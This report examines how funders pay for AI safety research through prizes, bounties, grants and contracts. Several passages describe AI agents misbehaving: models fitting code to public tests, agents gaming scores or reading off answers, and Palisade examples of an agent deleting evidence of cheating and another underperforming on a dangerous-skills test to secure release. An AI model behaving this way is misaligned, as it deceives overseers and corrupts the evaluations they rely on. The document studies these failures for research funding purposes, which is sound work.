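| Network | 256 wide, 8 layers | 256 wide, 32 layers | 1,024 wide, 16 layers |
| Budget per network, in operations | 68bn | 272bn | 2,199bn |
| Prizes for the three best scores | None | $25,000, $10,000, $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000, $10,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic contribution | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

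In every round, the computing budget is roughly enough to run the network on 65,000 inputs. In Phase 1, the organisers used about 15,000 times as much computation for their reference answers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

Under ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), a fifth of the main prize money goes to the method judged to most improve ARC's understanding of the problem. ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or code that nobody can decipher, even if they score well. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) adds that winners must release their code under an open-source licence or forfeit the prize. Without that condition, a funder that wants the result to be free for everyone might pay for a leaderboard score and never learn how the winner achieved it.

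### What the entrants did with it

ARC encouraged entrants to use AI models, partly to find out how far the models could get on a well-defined research metric. It also warned that the software that counts operations could be exploited in ways everyone would recognise as cheating, and held entrants responsible for whatever their AI tools did. During the warm-up, one entrant noticed a sudden improvement, asked a second model to check, and learned that the first model had fitted its program to the public test cases.

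In *predicting a network without running*, an account of Phase 1, jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd out of 311, writes that for most of the contest the best public score was about a thousand times better than any published technique could explain. AIcrowd removed the top two entries when it recalculated the scores in August. Another participant found an error that roughly doubled an entrant's effective budget, used it, then reported it and declared their own top-ten score invalid.

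The counter's weaknesses also hurt honest entrants, because the organisers kept repairing it. *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier*, a Phase 1 write-up, criticises three changes to the evaluation in three weeks. One change made the official score of the entry described in *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* 77% worse, although the entry hadn't changed. A team deciding whether to spend two months on a prize has to allow for such changes as well as for the difficulty of the research.

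The organisers had a good defence against another kind of gaming. Each entry ran on 50 public networks and 50 hidden ones, and an entrant noticed one whose use of compute differed suspiciously between the two groups. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a discussion started by marius_binner (2026), the organisers explained that they would decide the prizes by rerunning each team's chosen entries on new random networks, rather than by the results on either group. Generating new test cases costs almost nothing here, which is true for few research funders.

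The entrants produced a good deal of research, mostly on sampling. Several teams independently found the same set of 66,048 inputs, spread almost perfectly evenly in all directions. One entrant then proved that, for an idealised version of the network, no fixed set of that size with only positive weights could do more than about 0.02% better. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an AI-assisted survey by jamesrahenry (2026), includes this result and many others.

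ARC had strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling. Its own approach, cumulant propagation, follows the average, spread and skew of the values from layer to layer without running the network on any inputs. Entrants improved on this approach, and one team's version cut the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method, but its error was still about eight times that of the best sampling design. Another entrant calculated that a perfect version of the standard formula, tracking exact averages and correlations at every layer, would have placed only about fifth.

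These findings are valuable to ARC, but the prizes for the best scores would have paid nothing for them. The contribution prize could pay for them, but ARC planned to review roughly the ten best-scoring submissions, and possibly more, so it might not closely read a submission with an original method and a poor score.

The contribution prize also seems to have encouraged participants to share their work. Twenty published their findings, including long lists of failed ideas, which competitors normally keep to themselves. One write-up lists 54 families of methods that its author had ruled out. Even so, one entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions found 864 that beat his own, and almost none of them were documented.

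AI models did much of this work. According to nearly every late write-up, AI agents ran most of the experiments while a person directed and checked them. One entrant produced an 82-page report without opening a code editor during the contest. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. Using AI lets entrants explore many approaches at once with little effort, but ARC has to read more and longer reports, some containing explanations that their authors can't confirm. ARC asked entrants to label such passages as guesswork and said it might skip submissions that confidently made dubious claims.

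### How the rules changed

For Phase 2, the organisers changed both the task and how they enforced the rules. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that sampling had tended to win Phase 1, so the new networks were wider and shallower to make cumulant propagation more competitive. ARC had specified its task exactly but still found that it was paying for the wrong kind of progress. Because it had split the contest into phases, it could correct the specification before committing the larger prizes. The change also burdened entrants, since a method tuned to 32 narrow layers may be of little use on 16 wide ones.

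In Phase 1, a program could do arithmetic outside the official counter, but AIcrowd counted the time against it at an unfavourable rate. Phase 2 banned this. Software now checks every submission, sometimes with help from AI agents, and a person reviews any unclear cases. AIcrowd also cut each team's daily limit from 50 submissions to ten, which gives teams fewer chances to learn the public test cases by trial and error.

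Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, four weeks later than first scheduled. Before the deadline, the organisers planned to correct errors that entrants had reported in the counter, re-evaluate the affected submissions, and then let teams choose what to enter in the final test. An entrant who asked about payment gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The ranking decides who gets most of the money, but it will be limited evidence of whether ARC's approach works, because ARC chose the new networks to favour that approach. A Phase 2 win for the approach would not change the fact that it lost on the deeper networks of Phase 1.

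### Paying for examples of misbehaviour

A funder can also pay for evidence of a problem instead of a solution. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran such a bounty from 5 August to 9 September 2025. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade received 295 submissions and made nine awards totalling $3,750: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250.

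Palisade had eight criteria. Each example had to

- have the potential to spread widely among the public;
- involve something AI could do already or soon;
- present a threat that non-experts could grasp;
- cause real harm or an ethical violation;
- arise without a contrived prompt;
- be new;
- be explainable in two or three sentences;
- be plausible.

Each contributor supplied a self-contained computing environment, so Palisade could run an AI agent in it and see whether the behaviour occurred. A language model screened the records of these runs, and people made the final choice. In the winning example, an agent that had to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to solve it, then tried to delete the file recording that it had cheated. In another, an agent deliberately gave wrong answers on a test of dangerous skills, because a high score would have prevented its release.

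The bounty's weakest point is the requirement that misbehaviour arise spontaneously. Contributors could revise a scenario as often as they liked until an agent misbehaved. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that this is different from finding misbehaviour in ordinary use, and they did not vary the prompts to see which details mattered. The bounty therefore produced nine demonstrations that such behaviour can occur under particular conditions, but no estimate of how often it occurs. That may be enough for Palisade, which wanted to raise public awareness. Palisade also published the submissions so that other researchers could vary the prompts themselves.

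### Prizes for looking inside models

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out how it reaches its answers. A prize organiser can make this work easy to check by planting something in a model for researchers to find. In early 2026 the trading firm Jane Street, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, offered $50,000 in prizes for working out what triggered unusual behaviour that Jane Street had trained into three language models. Because Jane Street knew the triggers, it could recognise a correct solution at once. But a method that finds planted behaviour might miss behaviour that arose by accident in training.

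The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* uses models that other people built to win the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest that pays large prizes for AI systems that solve unseen mathematical problems. Entrants receive a model and a problem, and their method has to determine whether the model answers that problem robustly or relies on a misleading pattern. The organisers establish the correct classification by altering the problem and checking whether the model still solves it. The method that classifies the most cases correctly wins, and there is a separate ranking for methods that work on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

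The organisers call a model "robust" if it passed every check they ran, so a method that correctly detected a flaw those checks missed would lose marks. A method might also score well by learning to recognise particular models, since the practice data covers every type of model in the final test. But the organisers have dealt with the financing problem better than most. Anyone can submit a one-page proposal for access to up to 128 advanced processors, more than most university groups could afford. The main phase ended on 25 October 2026, and a workshop follows on 11 December.

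Martian, an AI company, chose a much broader target. It offered $1m for research on how language models write code, with applications due by 1 February 2026. It planned to split the money between grants for promising ideas and awards for finished work. Martian asked for fundamental progress, which no court or computer could verify, so applicants had to trust its judgement.

### What higher rewards did at Google

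None of these programmes shows how results would have changed with more or less money. Software security offers better evidence. Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main programme. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same.

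*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google researchers, examined 957 flaws that 487 people reported to the Google programme in 2023 and 2024. It compared them with 367 flaws from two other Google programmes that hadn't changed their rewards.

| Type of flaw | Reports a month before | Reports a month after | Change in reports | Change in average reward |
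|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% |

Reports about the most sensitive systems also rose, by three a month, though the two categories overlap. The total number of flaws reported rose by about 37%. After allowing for existing trends, Wang and colleagues found a jump in July 2024 in reports about the most sensitive systems, but could not distinguish the jump in the total from zero. High-value reports did not increase significantly in the comparison programmes. The money therefore probably had an effect, though the figures cover only six months after the change and a few reports a month in the most valuable categories.

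The higher rewards attracted a few very productive newcomers but did not increase the number of newcomers overall. People who had taken part before found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across flaws by chance and will report them for a modest sum, while professionals choose where to work based on pay. Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case Google's gain was partly those companies' loss.

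Raising a reward also costs the company more per additional report than the reward itself, because it pays the higher reward for reports it would have received anyway. Before Google raised its rewards, it spent about $7,600 a month on exceptionally good reports. Afterwards it spent about $60,700 a month and received 3.2 more of them each month. Each additional report therefore cost about $16,800, while the average reward was $13,000. That is still cheap if the flaw would have let someone into a major Google system.

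AI companies now run similar bounties for the safeguards on their models. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a new set of safeguards on its model Claude. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four who passed every level, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants. Google's experience suggests that a company looking for the most serious weaknesses should raise the rewards for those only, and judge the result by the quality of the reports. If every company raised its rewards at once, each would probably gain less than Google did, because they would be competing for the same experts.

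The comparison works best for failures that a reviewer can reproduce and rank by severity. It is much harder to set a reward for a report that a model seems subtly dishonest. Wang and colleagues also studied a period before AI tools changed the market. In 2025, worthless reports made with those tools flooded some bounty programmes, and the tools have since become much better at finding real flaws. A higher reward today may therefore attract more worthless reports as well as more valid ones.

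### What a dollar bought

The cost per entry has been low, even in the more generous contests.

| Programme | Prize money | Entries | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | About $60,000 | About 100 | About $600 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | $274,000 | 197 | About $1,400 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $55,000 | More than 80 | Less than $700 |
| Misalignment Bounty | $3,750 | 295 | About $13 |
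| White-Box Challenge, Phase 1 | $50,000 offered | 311 entrants | About $160 |

These figures leave out the organisers' spending on staff, computing and judging, which for the Misalignment Bounty almost certainly exceeded the prizes. They also leave out the entrants' time and expenses. If the 311 entrants in Phase 1 of the White-Box Challenge worked for 20 hours each, the prize money averaged about $8 an hour, and many of them were also paying for AI models. People accept such terms out of curiosity or in the hope of a job, which may be enough for a small contest, but a funder that wanted the same people for a year would have to pay them properly.

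A low price per entry doesn't show that a prize was a good use of money. The $274,000 that ARC paid for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge could have employed one or two researchers for a year, and nobody knows whether they would have produced better ideas. Many of the strongest entrants were already working on AI safety, so a prize may have changed only what they wrote about that month, or nothing at all. Comparing the two phases of the White-Box Challenge doesn't resolve this either, because the organisers changed the networks, the rules and the prize money at the same time.

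Google's study is more informative because some programmes kept their old rewards. A research funder with a dozen problems of similar difficulty could go further by randomly choosing half of them for prizes and spending the same amount on grants for the rest. Judges would then compare the results without knowing how each was funded. With only 12 problems, this would reveal only a large difference between prizes and grants, but even that can't be learned from the AI safety prizes described here.

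## How could a funder contract for alignment research?

Clancy and colleagues point out that a funder can't specify a safe AI system, so it can't pay for one on delivery. It can still offer a relative prize or, if it can recognise good teams, pay for research through contracts, joint ventures or coordinated programmes.

Alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, is hard to specify as a whole, but some parts of it are easier. A funder that can't define a safe AI system can still write a test that a lie detector for AI systems has to pass. It can also combine grants and prizes. Clancy and colleagues suggest using grants to pay for exploration that nobody would risk doing in the hope of a prize, then offering a prize for turning the discoveries into a finished result. They warn that a prize adds little where grants already pay for plenty of work towards the same goal.

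### How the Alignment Project pays

The largest recent example, the Alignment Project, relies on grants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched it in July 2025 with a coalition of other governments, companies and charities. The first round awarded more than £27m to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1m, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The average grant was about £450,000.

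AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 of all applications. Applicants first described the problem and their approach in up to 500 words. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week to assess these first applications on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its proposal with an AISI researcher who did not sit on the panel that made the final assessment.

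AISI normally pays each month in arrears, after the team has submitted a report on its milestones. The payments cover costs, so they differ from the milestone payments NASA used for its cargo spacecraft. DSIT, AISI's parent department, uses a template called the *Grant Funding Agreement* for the projects it funds itself. The template limits payment to eligible spending and contains no success fee. A team that does the agreed work collects the full grant even if it finds nothing useful, but a team that makes poor progress can lose future payments and may have to repay some or all of what it has received. Results affect pay only if the department decides that they show a lack of progress. Other members of the coalition may use different terms, and AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that companies may receive venture capital in exchange for shares.

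This is close to what Clancy and colleagues recommend for a funder that can recognise good teams but can't specify a solution. They favour research contracts partly because a team can change course when it learns something, but the template forbids the recipient to change the funded activities. The department can change them, so a team whose approach isn't working has to persuade an official to do so. The monthly reviews should make that easier.

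A funder could have offered a success fee for some of the projects. Two Stanford physicists are testing whether a change to one component of a language model makes training faster, which a funder could measure. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system whose reasoning is easier to inspect, but a court would struggle to decide when LawZero had succeeded.

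The timing of payment also matters. In an earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund, AISI planned to pay only when a project was complete. It switched to monthly payments after hearing from potential applicants, mainly to help small organisations with cash flow. Those teams did not risk losing their payment if a project failed despite an honest effort. With a success fee, they would face that risk as well as having to wait for the money.

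In February 2026 AISI said a second round would open that summer. It later said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### More money than grantmakers

Interest in paying for results grew in 2026 largely because donors expected to have far more money. When the AI company Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5tn, its seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112bn, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Earlier in the year, when the company was worth $380bn, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put the pledge at $37.8bn, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, had given away in its history. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety,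 and many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Advocates of pull funding argue that funders can't spend such sums through grants. Only a few dozen people make AI safety grants for a living, and each grant takes some of their time. A funder that names a result and a price can spend more without reading more proposals, and can reach people it has never heard of. Delaney adds that some researchers worry that taking money from an AI company's staff would hurt their reputation, and that independent judges with published criteria would reduce that worry.

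The main objection to a large prize is that alignment has few good measures of success, so the prize would reward whatever its measure captures. Delaney grants this and adds that a prize may draw people away from more important work that carries no prize. Delaney also says that a prize discourages sharing, but suggests that smaller payments for published partial results and promising failures would help.

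Prizes also take more work to run than their advocates tend to assume. In a reply to Delaney, a commenter who had run some wrote that organisers underrate the work of finding entrants, encouraging them and giving quick feedback. He thought the amount of prize money mattered less, and that a modest book review contest had found better writers than some lavish essay prizes. Organisers then have to judge the entries, and AI has made that job much larger. A prize saves grantmakers' time only if checking a result takes less expertise than choosing a team, which is true of a theorem that a computer can check but rarely of an essay.

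Another proposal is to judge the same work several times, because judging it is hard. A reader of Delaney's post suggested that juries award $10m to whoever did most to make things go well in a given year. Ten successive juries, one a year, would each make an award for that same year. Covering ten years of work this way would cost $1bn. This is retroactive funding, so it has the usual problem that people may not finance work in the hope of a later award. Repeated judging would at least let a later jury reward work whose value an earlier one had missed.

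### Which results could a third party check?

The table sorts possible targets roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Most of the categories come from Delaney's list of possible prizes, and several of the examples are invented.

| Field | A result to pay for | Who or what checks it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A proof that a program never sends data out of a sealed computer | A proof checker | A difference between the real computer and the one in the theorem |
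| Hardware for verifying compute use | A device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them | Laboratory tests of cost, speed and tampering | An attack that the testers didn't think of |
| AI control | A weak model that catches sabotage by a stronger one, within a fixed computing budget | Hidden test cases | Sabotage unlike the test cases |
| Interpretability | A method that finds behaviour planted in a model | Models whose secrets the funder knows | Behaviour that arose by accident |
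| Alignment science | The most useful paper of the year | A panel | Work whose value appears later |
| Policy | A better plan for regulating AI | A panel | Whether the plan would work |

Delaney considers hardware for verifying compute use the most promising category. Governments that agreed to stop training larger models would need a way to check on each other, and engineers can describe such a device in detail. A funder could offer a prize for a prototype or an advance market commitment (AMC) for a set number of devices. An AMC would lack willing buyers, though, because data centre operators wouldn't want a device that restricts their own chips unless a law or treaty required one. Until then, the funder would have to buy the devices itself or pay only for the prototype.

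Security is also harder to verify than cost or speed, because a device that survives every test may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody tried. The funder could hold back part of the fee for six months and offer a bounty to anyone who defeats the device in that time. Their attempts would still not match the effort a hostile government might make.

Delaney warns that a prize for a particular interpretability technique could be out of date within a year. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into readable pieces, have already lost favour. A contract that pays for finding a model's hidden behaviour, by any method, avoids this problem. Grants are a better fit for alignment science and policy. Delaney doubts that anyone could write a detailed technical prize for alignment science, and thinks policy is probably a poor fit for prizes of any kind.

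### AI agents as research teams

Where an alignment problem does have a reliable score, a funder may no longer need an outside team. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on one such problem, training a strong AI model with a weaker one as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the training recovers:

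score = (trained model − weak teacher) / (strong model's best − weak teacher).

A score of 0 means the strong model learned to do only as well as its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it could. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

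The best method also worked on new kinds of task, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tried only one method and scored it in a simple way, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail at full scale. The result still shows why a contract should pay for results on models the performer hasn't worked with.

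A second study by Anthropic's fellows covered more ground. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, took ten known faults of AI models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way of training it out of a small model. They could see their scores on three to five public tests but not the test questions. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method closed:

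share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the shares' product. A method that closes half the distance on each test scores 0.5. One that closes 90%, 60% and 0% has the same ordinary average but scores zero. This is a good defence against a performer who works only on the easy tests.

The top method also beat the untrained model on all ten faults in a further test that the agents never knew about. The study compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year. These people had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people could not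 test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This makes it less likely that the first study's disappointing result holds generally, although the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

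A pass mark can also let smaller losses through. The researchers in this study rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Those drops could be partly chance, but the fact that all ten scores fell suggests some real harm. A contract could deduct money for each point lost instead of allowing any loss up to a limit.

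### Post a prize or run the agents?

An agent in the second study cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost at most $960, plus the cost of the computers that trained the models, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. If a funder has a score this reliable, it should start by running agents itself.

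A prize would attract entrants who run the same agents, as most did in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. The funder would then pay, through a larger prize, for entrants to repeat one another's searches, and would lose the benefit of shared results. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents closed 23.3% of the distance with the forum and 17.1% without it. Each version ran only once, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

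Outside teams are still useful when they have equipment, data or ideas that the funder's agents lack. AI systems now prove famous theorems, even though a proof gets no credit until it is complete. This weakens the argument, made by some advocates of prizes, that agents need a score that rises gradually and that prizes are therefore better for targets that give no partial credit. A funder could sensibly run its agents first, then set the prize's pass mark above their best result. The deadline should be close, because a team in a three-year contest might do best to wait for a better model and use that.

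However the funder pays, it has to plan for gaming. In Anthropic's first study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the answer. The researchers caught and disqualified both. In the second study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had run the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

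Even a 2.4% rate of cheating matters, because a funder pays for the best of many attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one cheat among 150 attempts is 97%. If an undetected cheat always outscores an honest method, and the funder catches nine in ten cheats, the chance that a cheat wins is still about 31%. In the study, only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none won. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a team with £1m at stake would have more reason to.

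Luck alone can mislead a funder in the same way. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a typical error of three points, the top scorer will look about eight points better than it is. Testing the winner again on new material corrects this overestimate cheaply, but it doesn't expose a cheat that also works on the new material.

### An illustrative contract

The sums and probabilities in the following example contract are invented. A foundation wants a method for detecting whether an AI model has a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain company. The foundation can check whether a method works by planting such behaviours in models itself, as Jane Street did for its contest.

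The funder first runs AI agents on some practice models, and the agents' best method classifies 65% of the models correctly. The funder then signs contracts with four teams that plan to use different methods. The research would cost each team £400,000 over 18 months.

| Part of the contract | Terms | Average cost | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance payments | £150,000 to each team, in instalments | £600,000 | £600,000 |
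| Success fee | £1m to each team that passes the sealed test | £1m | £4m |
| Explanation prize | £200,000 for the best account of why a method works or fails | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Negative results | £25,000 for each useful failure, up to two per team | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Test models and judges | Paid by the foundation | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Total | | £2.4m | £5.4m |

In the sealed test, an outside group trains 40 models and keeps them secret. Half have a planted behaviour, and the rest have had the same amount of harmless extra training, so a method can't pass just by detecting that someone has altered a model. The group plants some of the behaviours with a technique not used in any of the practice models. Each team submits its program once and must classify at least 32 of the 40 models correctly.

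Someone who guessed would pass about once in 11,000 attempts. A method with 90% accuracy would pass 98% of the time, but one with 70% accuracy would still pass 11% of the time. Using more test models would separate the two methods better but cost more. The foundation may also want a separate limit on false alarms. If only one real model in 100 hid something, even the 90% method would raise about 11 false alarms for each correct detection.

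**The success fee.** Suppose a team that does the research properly has a 25% chance of passing, and one that takes a cheap shortcut has a 5% chance. The advance leaves each honest team with £250,000 to find. The explanation prize is worth £50,000 to it on average, since it has a one in four chance of winning, and nothing to a team that took the shortcut. The fee therefore has to make up the remaining £200,000:

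*F* = £200,000 / (0.25 − 0.05) = £1m.

This holds only if a team must return any part of the advance that it can't show it spent on the research. If the team could take the shortcut and keep the £150,000, the fee would have to be £1.75m. The formula ignores delay and the teams' dislike of risk, both of which would raise the fee.

Gaming would cost the foundation much more. If all the planted behaviours resembled those in the practice models, the shortcut might pass 20% of the time. The fee would then have to be £4m, and the foundation would pay an average of £4m in fees instead of £1m. The foundation can therefore justify spending £400,000 on good test models and judges.

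**The explanation prize.** A program can pass without anyone understanding how, and it may then fail on behaviours that nobody planted. A panel therefore ranks the teams' written explanations and must award the prize to one team, whether or not that team's program passed. To help the panel, the foundation could ask each team to predict which kinds of hidden behaviour its method would miss, then test the predictions on new models.

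**Negative results.** The foundation pays £25,000 for a failed approach if an outside researcher can reproduce the failure and at least one other team had listed the approach in its original plan. The second condition stops teams from collecting money for failures that AI agents produce in large numbers. The payment covers only the cost of documenting the work, but the report could save a rival from running an experiment that costs several times as much. Because every team that passes earns the full fee, helping a rival doesn't reduce a team's own chance of being paid.

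The contract ends after 18 months. If the four methods are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one team passes. Suppose instead that all four work only if planted behaviours leave a detectable trace, and that there is a 50% chance they do. If each team has a 50% chance of passing when there is a trace, the chance that at least one passes is 47%. After four failures, the probability that a trace exists would be only 6%. The foundation therefore promises at the start to give any unspent fees to another research programme, so that it isn't tempted to extend the contract.

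On average, the teams receive £1.8m for research that costs them £1.6m, leaving aside the payments for negative results. Grants would save the foundation £200,000. But if the teams worked less hard on grants, and each had a 20% chance of success instead of 25%, the chance of at least one success would fall from 68% to 59%. The contract would then be better if a working detector is worth more than about £2.1m to the foundation.

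The foundation could add a few models with accidental faults that an AI company has found but not yet announced, to see whether a method also finds behaviours that nobody planted. Such models are scarce, and the company would have to cooperate.

### A grand prize for solving alignment

Delaney also describes a much bolder option, a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment. The funder wouldn't need to write a technical specification, and would pay nothing until a varied panel of AI safety researchers agreed with high certainty that somebody had solved it. Delaney doesn't favour one big prize, because progress will probably come in many small steps.

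The prize would also have to be enormous. Suppose a team would spend £20m on an approach with a one in 200 chance of solving alignment. It would need a prize of £4bn to break even on average, or £8bn if it believes the panel would recognise a correct solution only half the time. If it also has to wait ten years for the money and its backers want a 15% annual return, it would need about £32bn. In the illustrative contract, each team needs only £1m, because the test is narrow, the wait is short and the foundation pays part of the cost as the work proceeds.

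A grand prize would pay nothing to the teams whose partial results made the solution possible. The commenter who stressed the work of finding entrants preferred a yearly award, like a Nobel prize for AI safety, with trusted judges choosing the best recent work. The main reward of such a relative prize would be prestige, so a laboratory would still need money for salaries while it did the research.

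The panel's mistakes would matter more than its delays. If a method for detecting planted behaviours wrongly passes the sealed test, the foundation loses £1m and other researchers can find the error. But AI companies might rely on a solution to alignment that a panel had wrongly accepted, using it in systems that people can't easily correct, and the damage would far exceed what the winner could repay. The panel would therefore have good reason to reject any solution unless it was nearly certain that the solution was correct. However, if teams expected the panel to accept only one correct solution in ten, the prize they needed would rise from £32bn to about £160bn.
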